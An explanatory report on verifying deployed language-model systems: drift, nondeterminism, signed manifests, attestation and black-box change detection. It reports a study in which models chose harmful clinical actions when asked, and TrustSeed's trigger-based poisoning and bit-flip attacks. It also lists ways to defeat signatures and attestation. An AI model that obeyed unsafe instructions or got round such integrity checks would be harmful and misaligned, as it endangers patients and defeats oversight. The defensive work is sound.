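The clearest evidence of data drift comes from older statistical predictors, not language models. The University of Pennsylvania's health system used an algorithm to identify cancer patients at high risk of dying, so that doctors could talk with them about their wishes. Ravi Parikh and colleagues reported in 2022 that it became about seven percentage points worse at identifying those patients during the Covid-19 pandemic. The algorithm had not changed, but patients were having fewer laboratory tests, which may have left it with less information.

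A pandemic is an extreme case, but slower changes can also make a fixed predictor less accurate. *Development and validation of self-monitoring auto-updating prognostic models of survival*, a paper on predictors for hospitalised Covid-19 patients, lists changes in the patients, new treatments, changes in preventive care and revised treatment procedures among the causes. A fixed predictor is trained on how patients fared under the care of its time. If a new treatment saves many patients who would have died under that care, the predictor will overestimate their risk of death.

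Standard measures can hide the decline. One of the most common, the AUROC, is the probability that a predictor ranks a randomly chosen patient who died above a randomly chosen one who survived. *Impact of the Covid-19 pandemic on the performance of machine learning algorithms* examined models that predict death after surgery, at a single hospital where about 1% of patients died. In some of its models the AUROC was almost unaffected by the pandemic, while the trade-off between precision and recall worsened drastically. (Precision is the share of flagged patients who actually die, and recall is the share of deaths that the model flags.)

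Suppose 100 of 10,000 patients die, and the model flags 70 of them along with 495 (5%) of the survivors. About 12% of the flagged patients die. If the model starts flagging 10% of the survivors instead, that share falls to under 7%, and doctors have nearly twice as many patients to review for the same 70 deaths. The AUROC might fall by only a few hundredths, because the model still ranks most survivors below most of the patients who die.

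In *Susceptibility of AutoML mortality prediction algorithms to model drift*, Kagerbauer, Ulm and colleagues (2024) trained models on 102,666 surgical cases from 2014 to 2019 to study whether certain training methods could prevent damage from model drift. Language models are open to the same problem, although the size of the effect in these studies does not transfer to them. A language model's weights reflect what was true when it was trained, and its document collection is only as current as its last update. For example, a law firm's assistant can lose accuracy overnight when a court overturns a precedent.

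The hospital can distinguish data drift from a changed system by keeping its January questions and asking them again in November. If the assistant answers them as it did in January but does worse on November's cases, either the cases or medicine itself has probably changed. If its answers to the old questions have shifted by more than they ordinarily vary, someone has probably changed the system.

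### Why temperature zero does not guarantee the same answer

Some of that variation comes from sampling, but outputs can still vary when an operator sets the temperature to zero. In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Thinking Machines Lab, September 2025), Horace He gave Qwen3-235B, an open-weight model, the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. The model produced 80 different answers, and the most common appeared 78 times. All of the answers were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". Both are correct, so the number of distinct answers overstates how much they disagreed.

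The cause is rounding. Computers store these numbers with a limited number of digits, so the order of addition can affect a sum. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits. Adding 4 to 1,000 gives 1,004, which rounds to 1,000. Adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. If the machine adds the two 4s first, it gets 8, and adding that to 1,000 gives 1,008, which rounds to 1,010.

The order of additions varies with server traffic. A provider processes requests from several users together, in a batch. The computation runs through small programs called kernels, which split long sums into pieces so that many parts of the processor can work at once, and the fastest way to split them depends on the batch size. The doctor's answer can therefore depend on how many other people are using the service at that moment, although none of their text leaks into it. Thinking Machines Lab rejects the popular explanation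 that the variation comes from parallel parts of the processor finishing in an unpredictable order, because repeating the same matrix multiplication on the same data always gives an identical result, and the computation behind an answer normally avoids operations that depend on timing.

Rounding differences are tiny, so they should change the chosen token only when two candidates are almost tied. Server load will not remove a warning that the model gives a probability of 0.7. But once one token differs, everything after it can differ too. If the model gives "avoid" and "monitor" nearly equal probabilities, two doctors who ask the same question an hour apart may get different advice, even though the system has not changed.

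Thinking Machines Lab wrote kernels that split the sums the same way regardless of batch size, and all 1,000 answers were then identical. The method was slower. In a test with a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 42 seconds with the improved version of the method and 26 seconds without it. Later that month, LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) announced that SGLang, a program for serving models, had a deterministic mode based on this work. Operators with their own machines can use such a mode, but customers of a closed API depend on the provider to offer one. Even with these kernels, a different processor or software version may round differently, so a hardware upgrade can change answers.

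A fault in a deployed system can look like ordinary random variation. Anthropic's dropped-token fault appeared only at certain batch sizes, and the same prompt could succeed on one request and fail on the next. A pharmacist who got a bad answer, asked again and got a good one would naturally have blamed chance. Operators need to repeat the prompt many times to tell the two apart, because a fault of this kind raises the long-run error rate and ordinary variation does not.

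### One line in the prompt, and ten runs of the same question

In *Obedience to Unsafe Clinical Instructions*, a large experiment from the Icahn School of Medicine at Mount Sinai, Omar, Agbareia and colleagues (2026) measured how much a short addition to the prompt can change a model's choices and how often those choices vary between runs. They gave 20 language models clinical cases containing an unsafe request. In one case, the patient's chart called for repeat blood tests within a week of discharge, and someone asked the model not to arrange them, to reduce workload. The model had to choose among four actions, two harmful and two safe. Some requests added pressure, such as an order from a superior or an assurance that someone else would bear responsibility. In some runs, the prompt also included a short reminder, for example to "verify or escalate rather than proceed" if a choice conflicted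 with policy or patient safety.

A reminder reduced the share of harmful answers from 16.6% to 10.1%. Market Business News, reporting on the version published in *Communications Medicine* in September 2026, adds that 19 of the 20 models improved. It describes the models as open-weight, but the preprint lists some proprietary ones. The reduction was larger in cases adapted from real discharge records, from 46.6% to 24.5%, than in cases the researchers had written themselves, from 10.6% to 7.2%.

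These rates do not estimate the danger to patients, because the researchers designed every case to encourage harmful choices, the multiple-choice format left out most of a clinician's work, and the more than ten million answers came from repeated runs of 601 cases. The comparison between prompts is more informative, since the cases were the same with and without the reminder. Without the reminder, an order from a superior raised the rate of harmful choices only from 14.3% to 16.0%. The one-sentence reminder from whoever writes the prompt therefore had a larger average effect than the pressure the researchers put into the request.

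An earlier Mount Sinai study supports the same conclusion. Researchers put invented diseases, symptoms or tests into patient scenarios, and the models often confidently elaborated on them, according to The Independent's *AI chatbots ‘highly vulnerable’ to repeating false medical information, experts warn*. Adding a one-line caution that the information might be inaccurate cut these errors nearly in half.

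If a hospital's approved prompt contains such a reminder, deleting it as clutter is likely to lead to more harmful choices. On the discharge cases, removing it would have nearly doubled them. Adding a sensible line isn't necessarily safe either. One of the 20 models did not improve with the reminder, and Anthropic's limit on length also looked harmless to the people who wrote it. A line's effect depends on the model, so a model upgrade can undo a prompt's benefit even if nobody edits the prompt.

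For the journal version, the researchers ran each combination of model, case and prompt ten times. In 80.4% of these groups of ten, all the answers fell into the same category. Only some of the other groups switched between safe and harmful choices. UA.News' *Safety reminders reduced potentially harmful AI choices* notes that the researchers shuffled the order of the options, so part of the variation may come from a model's tendency to pick options in certain positions rather than from chance.

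A test that asks each question once gives weak evidence about any particular question. Suppose a model makes the harmful choice on a question in three runs out of ten. A hospital that runs the question once will see a safe answer and record a pass 70% of the time. Ten independent runs would all be safe only about 3% of the time. Rarer failures need far more runs to detect, since a model that fails once in 50 runs still has about an 82% chance of passing all ten.

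A single run is also a poor baseline for later comparison. If the hospital recorded one safe answer in January and gets a harmful one in November, it cannot tell whether the model has changed or would have given the harmful answer one time in three all along. To tell, it needs to have asked the question many times before approval and recorded how often the answer was harmful. The Mount Sinai researchers advise hospitals and developers to automate such tests and repeat them after every model update, but an operator can do this only for updates it knows about.

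## Checking that the approved components are the ones running

A hospital that kept only its January test results can tell in November that its assistant behaves differently, but not which component changed. If it also recorded the components in January, it can compare each one with the version now in use. This check is most useful to an operator that runs the model on its own machines, and least useful to a customer of a closed API, who cannot see most of the components.

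### The manifest and the check at start-up

The record is a manifest of component hashes. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a format from the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) in which a single signature covers the whole manifest. If each file had its own signature, someone could pair this year's weights with last year's tokenizer, and both signatures would still be valid. NVIDIA signs each model version in this format. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* announced version 1.0 of a free tool that signs a model with one command and checks it against a claimed signer with another.

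A developer's signature covers only the files the developer shipped. A talk at SciPy (2025), a conference on scientific computing in Python, proposed extending the signing format to datasets and other associated files, all listed in one manifest. The hospital needs something like this because most of its assistant did not come from the model's developer.

| Component | What the manifest records | Example of a change that breaks the match |
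|---|---|---|
| Weights and tokenizer | A hash of every file | A compressed copy replaces the full one |
| System prompt | A hash of the complete text | Someone deletes the line that puts the most severe interaction first |
| Document collection | A hash of each monograph and guideline, and of the search index | Someone withdraws a guideline |
| Settings | A hash of one file with the temperature, the answer's maximum length and the number of passages to retrieve | Someone raises the temperature |
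| Tools | A hash of each tool's code, but not of the live patient data it fetches | A tool starts to return kidney function in a different unit |
| Serving software | A hash of the complete software image, with the driver and processor versions | An engineer updates a library |
| Output processing | A hash of the filters and templates | A stricter filter removes warnings about bleeding |

The prompt, documents and settings are easy to leave out of the check because they are rarely stored with the weights. Staff may edit the prompt through a web page, the monographs may be stored on a publisher's server, and the application may send the temperature with each question. But a higher temperature can change an answer even if the weights stay the same.

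The check itself has four steps.

1. After the January test, a program hashes every component and writes the manifest. Someone with authority to approve the system signs it.
2. Whenever the assistant starts, a small checking program verifies the signature.
3. It then hashes the components that are present and compares them with the list. It also looks for files that are not on the list, because an extra guideline can change an answer as easily as an altered one.
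4. If everything matches, the assistant starts. If anything differs, the program refuses to start it and names the component.

The check has to come before loading, since some model formats can run code as they load. Settings also need a standard layout before hashing. Otherwise, moving the temperature from the first line to the third will change the hash even though the settings are the same.

Blocking startup may leave a doctor on a night shift without the assistant. The hospital can limit the disruption by keeping the last approved version ready or by sending doctors to its ordinary interaction database. Starting the assistant anyway and writing a warning to a log file would keep the service up, but the doctor would never see the warning.

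A start-up check also misses changes made while the assistant is running, such as an edit to the prompt. The prompt is small enough to hash again before every question. Jamshidi, Nafi and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable Manifest Signing and Transparency Enforcement for Secure MCP-Based LLM Pipelines*, go further and sign a separate manifest for each request a model makes to a tool. Their system checks that the request is recent, unaltered and within policy before the tool runs, and verification took at most 9.4 milliseconds on small devices. They report that it rejected more than 98.7% of bad requests. About one in a hundred could still have got through, which is surprisingly many for a check of fixed rules.

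### What a valid signature leaves open

Anyone who can rewrite the manifest can defeat the check. *Modelstamp* (Dhekne, 2026) presents a Python library that records a model's hash and details of the surrounding software in a manifest, and checks both before loading the model. Dhekne tested it against eight kinds of interference. It rejected four, including an altered model file and a manifest signed with the wrong key. It accepted the other four, as Dhekne had predicted. In one, the attacker replaced both the model and an unsigned manifest so that they matched. In another, the attacker held the secret key. In a third, the attacker restored an older model with its own valid manifest.

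The hospital should therefore sign its manifest and keep the signing key away from the administrator who can edit the prompt. Modelstamp uses the same secret for signing and checking, so a machine that can check a manifest can also forge one. A public-key signature avoids this. A restored old version is the easiest problem to overlook because its signature is still valid. Last year's guidelines, for example, may contain a dose that doctors no longer recommend. The signed manifest therefore needs a version number, and the checking program must reject any version below a set minimum.

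A valid signature from the right signer on the right version does not show that the file is harmless. OpenSSF's *What's in the SOSS?* (2026), a podcast on open-source security, points out that nobody can find malicious behaviour just by looking at a model's weights. In *TrustSeed*, Alsharkawy, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) showed how hard such behaviour can be to detect. They retrained two small language models on 2,000 examples, 10% of which they had altered to include a trigger and the attacker's preferred answer. The models then gave that answer every time the trigger appeared, while their accuracy on ordinary inputs hardly changed.

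### The same weights on different software

A hash of the weights does not detect changes in the software that runs them, which can also alter the answers. To test whether Modelstamp detects such changes, Dhekne saved models in one software environment and checked them in another, in 14 combinations. Modelstamp identified every relevant library that had changed, and gave no warning when six unrelated packages changed at once. By default, it refuses to load a model whose file has changed, but if only a library has changed, it gives a warning and loads the model anyway.

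Dhekne did not measure whether any of these changes altered a model's answers, so the experiments show that the check works but not how often it matters. Modelstamp is also poorly suited to language models in its current form. It tracks nine Python packages, mostly for older statistical models, but not PyTorch, which many language models run on, or the drivers and low-level NVIDIA software that control the graphics processor (GPU). Its list would not cover a compiler bug like the one that made Anthropic's servers drop the most likely token.

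The hospital can instead hash the complete software image, as in the table. This catches more changes, but a security patch to an unrelated package will also change the hash, and someone will have to decide each time whether the change matters. Modelstamp's shorter list reduces these alarms but may omit a package that later causes a fault.

### The time it takes to hash a large model

In Dhekne's benchmark, checking a file of one gibibyte (about 1.07 GB) took 3.3 seconds. At that speed, checking a 70-billion-parameter model stored at 16 bits per parameter would take more than seven minutes. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (Spoczynski and Melara, 2025) similarly estimates several minutes for a 100 GB model. A hospital that restarts its assistant once a week can accept this delay, but a provider that starts extra servers whenever traffic rises will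 be tempted to skip the check.

The delay is partly due to the usual hash functions, in which each step needs the result of the previous one, so a processor with thousands of parallel units can't speed them up. *Sentry* (Gan and Ghodsi, 2025) avoids this by cutting the weights into blocks of 8,192 bytes and hashing the blocks simultaneously on a GPU. It then hashes the results in pairs and repeats this until one hash is left. This structure is called a Merkle tree.

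Sentry's fastest version was between 11 and 269 times as fast as conventional signing software on a CPU, the computer's main processor. The 269 figure is for the SHA-3 hash function. With the more common SHA-256, which modern CPUs have special instructions to accelerate, the best result was about 52 times as fast. The largest model tested, GPT2-XL, has 1.6 billion parameters and took up to 26 seconds to hash on a CPU. Models in current use are often far larger and spread over several GPUs, so these speedups may not hold for them. Hashing a file as a tree gives a different final hash from hashing it in an ordinary pass, so the manifest has to record the method as well as the hash.

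Merkle trees are useful for the document collection too. If the hospital has 8,192 documents, the tree has 13 levels above the documents' own hashes. When a pharmacist replaces one guideline, the program only needs to recompute that document's hash and the 13 above it.

Hashing on the GPU also removes an opportunity for tampering. Spoczynski and Melara explain that when the CPU checks the weights and then copies them to the GPU, an attacker with access to memory can alter them between the check and their first use. Sentry instead hashes the copy already in GPU memory.

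### Changes in memory after loading

The weights can still change while the model is running. A hardware fault can flip a bit from 0 to 1, and an attacker can do so deliberately, for instance by accessing neighbouring memory cells so rapidly that they disturb each other. Alsharkawy and colleagues reduced one model's accuracy at classifying text from 94% to 50% by flipping just three carefully chosen bits.

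Their protocol, TrustSeed, checks for such changes without hashing the whole model again. The operator keeps a clean reference copy on its own server. The server sends the machine running the model a random token and a secret random number, called a seed. A protected part of the machine uses the seed to choose some of the weights and alter them, and the server makes the same alterations to the reference copy. Each model then processes the token once. The machine and the server each hash the values in the model's last hidden layer together with the output probabilities, and the server compares the two hashes. Afterwards, the machine reverses the alterations.

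Without the seed, an attacker who had kept a clean copy of the model could work out the correct response to each token in advance and return it while a tampered model answered the users.

Alsharkawy and colleagues tested TrustSeed against bit flips, poisoned training data, and a direct edit to 2% of a model's weights, and it detected all three. On a computer with a powerful graphics card, TrustSeed was 41 times as fast as hashing the full model for RoBERTa, the smallest of the three models, and 127 times as fast for GPT-2 XL, the largest. On two small devices, it was 7 to 30 times as fast.

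TrustSeed caught the damaging bit flips that the researchers had selected, but it detected a single random flip only about 70% of the time and needed seven flips to reach 100%. The paper's abstract therefore overstates the results when it describes TrustSeed as reliably detecting changes to a single bit. One reason for the missed flips may be that a test with one token doesn't use all of the model's weights. In GPT-2, some weights determine how strongly each token influences the others, so they have no effect when there is only one token. Repeating the test with a different single token would not reveal changes to those weights.

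TrustSeed would also be harder to use on a busy server. The two hashes must match exactly, so ordinary rounding differences could make an unaltered model fail the test unless the server runs in a deterministic mode on the same kind of hardware as the reference copy. The method also cannot check a closed model, because the operator needs a copy of the weights.

### Trusted execution environments and remote attestation

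The start-up check also relies on the machine that performs it. A cloud company that controls that machine could run a cheaper model and report the approved model's hashes. A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a part of the hardware that isolates a program from everything else on the machine, including the owner's software. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, describe a current version that combines Intel's TDX, for the CPU, with a confidential mode on NVIDIA's GPUs. The hardware encrypts the program's memory and the traffic between the chips, and detects tampering with that memory.

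Remote attestation lets the hospital check such a machine from a distance.

1. When the protected program starts, the CPU computes a measurement, which is a hash of the software loaded at launch. The GPU prepares a report on its own state.
2. The hospital sends a fresh random number. The machine returns the measurement and the GPU's report together with this number, signed with keys that the hardware protects. The number prevents the machine's owner from sending back an old report.
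3. The hospital checks that the signatures trace back to Intel and NVIDIA, and that the measurement is the one it expects.
4. Only then does it send a patient's details, over an encrypted connection that ends inside the protected program.

The measurement covers only the software present at launch. The protected program may load the weights, the prompt or the documents from a disk later. To cover them, the program itself must check them against the manifest and refuse anything that does not match. A correct measurement then shows that the program contains this check.

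The hospital also has to know which measurement to expect. If the cloud company just publishes one, a match shows only that the company is running the software it measured, whatever that software does. Someone independent needs to read the source code, build the program from it, and get the same measurement.

Even then, the hospital must trust Intel and NVIDIA to have designed the chips correctly and protected the keys. It must also trust the people who wrote the measured program, since an attacker can exploit a flaw in it after launch without changing the measurement. Spoczynski and Melara list several ways to defeat attestation, including altering firmware to give false measurements, using hardware that imitates a TEE, and extracting the signing keys by observing a chip's power use or timing. An attacker with such a key could sign a false report for an ordinary machine. Alsharkawy and colleagues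 cite VoltJockey, a 2019 attack that defeated an earlier Intel TEE by using software to disturb the processor's voltage. TEEs therefore make cheating much harder for the machine's owner, but not impossible.

A TEE can also be genuine but badly configured. Wang, Waqas and Smith (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX*, ran their tests without Secure Boot, which blocks unapproved software at start-up. Asad and Grunseid had to put the GPU in debug mode for some of their measurements. Both settings are reasonable in a speed test, but a hospital should not send patient data to a machine in either state.

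The two benchmarks differ on how much protection slows the models. Asad and Grunseid, who work at the company Confidential.ai, ran the same models with protection on and off on a machine with eight NVIDIA B200 GPUs. Protection reduced the rate of text generation by about 1–3% with well-tuned software and by 30–40% with unmodified software. Much of the difference comes from the many small commands that the CPU sends to the GPU. Each took about 3.5 microseconds normally and 15.7 with protection on. In a simulated step of 181 commands, protection made the work 2.4 times slower, but bundling the commands cut the slowdown to 4%.

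Wang and colleagues at Anonym, part of Mozilla, tested the older H100 GPU. Requests took 21% longer with one model and 27% longer with another. Total output fell by about 15% and 17%. (The paper reports 17.7% and 21.1% for output because it divides the difference by the lower, protected rate.) A hospital that asks a few hundred questions a day would barely notice even the worst of these slowdowns, but for a provider with thousands of GPUs, losing 15% of output is a serious expense that may discourage it from offering attestation.

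Operators can rent suitable machines. Google Cloud offers one with a single H100 and Intel TDX, which Wang and colleagues used to run Qwen3-30B-A3B, an open-weight model. A hospital could do the same with its own choice of model, prompt and document collection. With a closed model, it has to wait for the provider to offer this. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) describes TEEs as a promising way to prove which model an API is serving, but notes that this depends on providers adopting them. A provider could include a hash of its weights in the attested report without revealing the weights themselves, and the hospital could compare hashes to see whether the weights had changed between January and November. The hospital would need further evidence to tie the report to a particular answer.

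### What a pinned version promises

Without attestation, the customer of a closed API can usually identify the model only by its name. Some names are aliases, which the provider can redirect to a newer model when it chooses. A pinned version has a fixed name, often including a date, which the provider promises not to redirect. A bank that uses an alias may get a new model overnight. If it pins the version, it should keep the old model until it decides to move or the provider retires that version.

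Pinning is worth doing because it removes one of the most common causes of silent change, but the answer also depends on things that can change while the model's name stays the same. Cai and colleagues point out that a provider could compress a model, or send some requests to a different one when servers are busy, while still charging for the model the customer named. This can also happen by accident, as it did in Anthropic's misrouting fault. The provider can also change the serving software, the hardware, and its own instructions and filters without changing the model's name.

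Whether such a change breaks the provider's promise depends on how the contract defines "version". The bank should ask whether the term covers only the weights as the developer trained them, or also the number of bits used to store each weight, the provider's added instructions and the default settings. It should also ask how much notice it will get of changes to anything the term doesn't cover. Even if the definition is broad, the bank has to rely on the provider's word because it has no file to hash.

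The model name returned with an answer is no better evidence, because the provider's software writes it. Asking the model does not help either. Cai and colleagues asked several open-weight models questions such as "Who are you?", 500 times each. The answers gave at most the model's family and developer, and direct questions about size or compression succeeded less than 5% of the time. In another test, three other models generally identified themselves as Llama, a model from Meta, when a system prompt told them they were.

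An operator that uses a closed API can still make a manifest for its own side of the system. A hospital, for example, can hash its prompt, documents, tools and output filters, and can set the temperature in every request instead of relying on a default that the provider might change. It can record the weights only by version name.

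## Detecting a change from the answers alone

A bank that cannot inspect a model's weights can still examine its answers. It can use them to try to find out whether the endpoint (the address at which a provider serves a particular model) has changed since last month, and whether the endpoint is running the model named on the invoice.

Whether an endpoint has changed and whether it runs the named model are separate questions. If a host has run a compressed copy since the day the bank signed up, a comparison with last month's answers will show no difference. A provider that announces an upgrade and moves every customer to it has changed the endpoint without deceiving anyone about the model's name. An operator with an approved baseline mostly needs to know about changes, because its January test describes only what the endpoint was running in January. The model's identity matters more before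 approval, or when the bank chose the model because of someone else's tests.

Operators need only a model's earlier answers as a reference to test whether it has changed. Checking whether a model is the one named requires a trustworthy copy of the named model, which in practice limits this check to open-weight models.

### Model Equality Testing

*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) treats detecting a change and detecting a substitution as one statistical problem. The auditor collects answers from a reference and from the endpoint, using the same prompts and settings, and tests whether both sets could have come from the same distribution. The reference is the endpoint's own earlier output when testing for a change, and the developer's published weights when testing for a substitution.

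Sampling makes single answers differ even when the model is the same, so the test compares how similar the answers are within each set and between the sets. Its statistic, the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), is

MMD = E[*k*(*y*, *y*′)] + E[*k*(*z*, *z*′)] − 2E[*k*(*y*, *z*)].

Here *y* and *y*′ are two reference answers to a prompt, *z* and *z*′ are two of the endpoint's answers to the same prompt, E is the average over such pairs, and *k* measures similarity. Gao and colleagues got the best results with a simple *k* that counts the positions at which two answers have the same token.

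Suppose a hospital collects 50-token answers to the warfarin question in January and again in November. Two January answers agree at 20 positions on average, and so do two November answers, but a January answer and a November answer agree at only 17. The MMD is then 20 + 20 − 2 × 17 = 6, whereas it would be close to zero if nothing had changed.

The hospital can use a permutation test to find out whether an MMD of 6 is larger than chance would produce. The hospital pools all the answers, splits them at random into two sets of the original sizes, and recalculates the MMD, repeating this 1,000 times. If 10 of the 1,000 splits give an MMD of 6 or more, the p-value is 1%. A p-value is the probability of a result at least this extreme if nothing has changed, so a hospital that raises an alarm whenever the p-value falls below 5% has a false-alarm rate of about 5%.

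Counting the positions where two answers have the same token is crude, because one extra word at the start of an answer shifts every later token. More precise alternatives need more data. Checking whether whole answers are identical would detect any difference given enough samples, but two long answers are almost never identical, so a small sample may contain no matches. Checking only whether each answer is correct ignores everything else about it.

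Gao and colleagues tested the method on 25 prompts from Wikipedia in five languages, with an average of ten answers to each. Its median power was 77.4% against compressed and watermarked versions of five models. It was much weaker against the mildest compression, from 32 to 16 bits per weight. It also detected fine-tuning more than half the time after a single pass through 1,000 training examples, even when those examples were computer code and the test prompts were still from Wikipedia. This is encouraging for a bank, which cannot know in advance what subject a provider's next round of training will cover. (A change that appears only in response to a particular trigger is another matter, since no practical number of prompts can rule it out.)

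A test of 31 commercial endpoints serving four of Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024 found that eleven gave answers that differed from those of the weights Meta had published. Some differed by more than if the host had substituted another model. The test cost less than $1 per endpoint. A wrongly implemented sampling setting would also make the answers differ, so the result does not show that the hosts were cheating. The models are now old, but later methods build on the same comparison of two samples and use the test as a benchmark.

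### Stability Monitor

A $1 test is cheap to run once a quarter but expensive to run every hour. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (Leshin, Shah and colleagues, 2026) describes Stability Monitor, a system that the company Project VAIL runs for frequent checks.

1. The system sends a fixed set of prompts to the endpoint, several times each, for a total of 800 requests. Each request involves only a few tokens.
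2. It converts every response into an embedding, a list of numbers arranged so that similar texts lie close together. The embeddings of all 800 responses are the endpoint's fingerprint.
3. Every few hours, it takes a new fingerprint and measures its distance from the baseline.
4. It uses a permutation test to turn that distance into a p-value, and combines this with the p-values since the baseline.
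5. If the combined evidence passes a threshold, it records a change and makes the latest fingerprint the new baseline.

For each prompt, the system uses the energy distance:

*D* = 2E‖*X* − *Y*‖ − E‖*X* − *X*′‖ − E‖*Y* − *Y*′‖,

where *X* and *X*′ are embeddings from the baseline, *Y* and *Y*′ are embeddings from the new fingerprint, and ‖*X* − *Y*‖ is the distance between two of them. The distance between fingerprints is the sum of *D* over all prompts. The structure is that of the MMD with the signs reversed, because it uses distances instead of similarities. Comparing embeddings avoids the problem of the extra word, since two sentences that differ by one word usually have similar embeddings.

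Leshin and colleagues tested the system on models they hosted themselves, taking a fingerprint every hour. After a few fingerprints, they made one change and left the system running.

| What they changed | Example | Fingerprints until detection |
|---|---|---|
| Model family | Qwen to Llama | 1 |
| Model version | Qwen2.5-0.5B to Qwen3-0.6B | 1 |
| Serving software | vLLM to Transformers | 1 |
| Compression | Qwen2.5-14B from 16 to 8 bits per weight | 1 |
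| Temperature | 0.7 to 0.6 | 18 |

Detecting the temperature change took 14,400 requests, which is 18 hours if the system takes a fingerprint every hour and three days if it takes one every four hours. No single fingerprint was enough, so the system had to combine evidence from several. It recorded one change per intervention and none before it, but there were too few fingerprints before each intervention to give a good estimate of how often false alarms would occur over a year.

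On commercial endpoints, the system found large differences between hosts of the same open-weight model, Kimi-K2-0905-Instruct. In November 2025, almost every fingerprint of DeepInfra's copy triggered a change event, while the copy hosted by Moonshot, the model's developer, triggered none. DeepInfra is unlikely to have changed the model every few hours. Leshin and colleagues point out that a host may spread requests over machines with different hardware and software, in which case the endpoint is always somewhat unstable and "change" is not quite the right word. A hospital might still prefer the steadier host, since a test run in January would better describe how it behaves later. In December, the system flagged a third host, Parasail, which confirmed that it had moved to another hardware supplier after a machine failed. This is one of the few such alarms that anyone has verified.

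### What token probabilities add

When an API returns token probabilities, a much smaller test is enough. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* describes one that sends a single letter, "x", and asks for one token in reply. The reply includes the logprobs of the likeliest tokens. These fluctuate slightly between identical requests, so the test repeats the request and averages. If *aᵢ* is the average logprob of token *i* in the earlier sample, *bᵢ* is its average in the later one, and *n* is the number of tokens observed, the statistic is

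*S* = (1/*n*) Σᵢ |*aᵢ* − *bᵢ*|.

A permutation test then gives the p-value. Fine-tuning and compression usually alter weights throughout a model, so they slightly change its response to almost any prompt, even one unrelated to medicine or lending, such as the letter "x".

The researchers compared logprob tracking with Model Equality Testing and with a benchmark of 100 algebra questions, using 290 altered versions of five small models. Some alterations were as slight as one step of fine-tuning on one example. They measured each test by its AUROC, which here is the probability that the test gives a higher score to a comparison with an altered model than to a comparison of the original with itself. Logprob tracking had an AUROC of 0.915 and would cost $0.14 for a year of hourly checks at the prices of OpenAI's GPT-4.1. The algebra questions had an AUROC of 0.878 and would cost $332, while Model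 Equality Testing had an AUROC of 0.670 and would cost $146.

Model Equality Testing did worse here than its 77.4% power might lead one to expect, because many of the alterations were far smaller than compressing a model. Every method had difficulty detecting LoRA, a popular form of fine-tuning that trains a small add-on instead of all the weights, because it changes the model much less than full fine-tuning does in the same number of steps.

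They also checked 189 commercial endpoints every hour for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes at 29 endpoints and 7 of 10 providers, a rate of 0.86 changes per endpoint per year. They raised an alarm only when the statistic was at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average and also large in absolute terms. Because the statistic compared each day's samples with the previous day's, it could have missed a change that a provider phased in over several weeks.

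Nobody confirmed any of the 37 suspected changes. The researchers asked some providers about the earlier ones. xAI and Fireworks did not reply, and Lambda and Nebius declined to give details, though Nebius said it makes changes regularly. One suspected change was probably trivial, because the tokens had new spellings but the same probabilities. Open-weight models accounted for 34 of the 37, but most of the endpoints served such models. OpenAI's 19 endpoints showed no changes.

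The main obstacle is that most endpoints do not return logprobs. Only 164 of the 710 endpoints that the researchers could reach through OpenRouter, a service that connects customers to many providers, returned them. A provider can also obstruct the method without hiding logprobs. In September 2025, OpenAI began requiring at least 16 tokens of output from its GPT-4.1 models when customers reached them through OpenRouter, which makes a one-token test impossible there.

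### Inputs with two nearly tied answers

Some of the same researchers then looked for a test that is nearly as sensitive but needs only text. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) presents B3IT, a method that relies on border inputs, prompts for which two or more tokens tie for the model's top choice.

When two words are tied, a small change to the model is easier to detect at low temperature. Suppose "avoid" and "monitor" have the same raw score, and a change to the model raises the score of "avoid" by 0.01. At a temperature of 1, the probability of "avoid" rises from 50% to 50.2%, which would take hundreds of thousands of answers to detect reliably. At a temperature of 0.01 it rises to 73%, and at 0.001 to more than 99.99%, so "monitor" almost disappears from the answers. If "avoid" had already been 2 points ahead, the model would have chosen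 it almost every time at low temperature both before and after the change, and no practical number of answers would have revealed the difference.

Chauvin and colleagues state this as a theorem about how easily the best possible test can detect a small change. They measure detectability by a signal-to-noise ratio,

SNR² = *h*ᵀ*J*ᵀΣ*Jh* / *τ*²,

where *τ* is the temperature, *h* is the direction in which the weights change, *J* describes how the raw scores respond to the weights, and Σ = diag(*p*) − *pp*ᵀ depends on the token probabilities *p*. The formula is simpler than it looks. *Jh* lists how far the change moves each token's score, and the numerator is the variance of those movements when one picks tokens with their probabilities *p*. Let *k* be the number of tokens that share the highest score. Then, as *τ* approaches zero:

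- if *k* = 1, SNR² approaches 0;
- if *k* ≥ 2, SNR² grows without limit, unless the change moves all the tied scores by the same amount.

When a single token is most likely, the probabilities of the others shrink exponentially as the temperature *τ* falls, so the variance divided by *τ*² goes to zero. When several tokens tie for most likely, they keep equal probabilities at any temperature. The variance then stays above zero while *τ*² shrinks, so the ratio grows without limit. Chauvin and colleagues call this sudden difference between the two cases a phase transition.

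Exact ties are common in practice, although in theory they should almost never happen. Chauvin and colleagues attribute this to rounding and to small variations in how servers compute the same request. A host that ran its model fully deterministically would break every tie the same way each time, so there would probably be no border inputs to find at temperature zero.

An auditor can search for border inputs without any knowledge of the model. The auditor sends random one-token prompts three times each at temperature zero and keeps those that produce more than one answer. If two answers to a prompt are equally likely, three tries have a three in four chance of producing both. For most of the commercial endpoints, the search took fewer than 1,500 requests. The auditor then sends each chosen prompt 50 times and records how often each answer appears. Each later check sends five prompts three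 times each, for a total of 15 requests.

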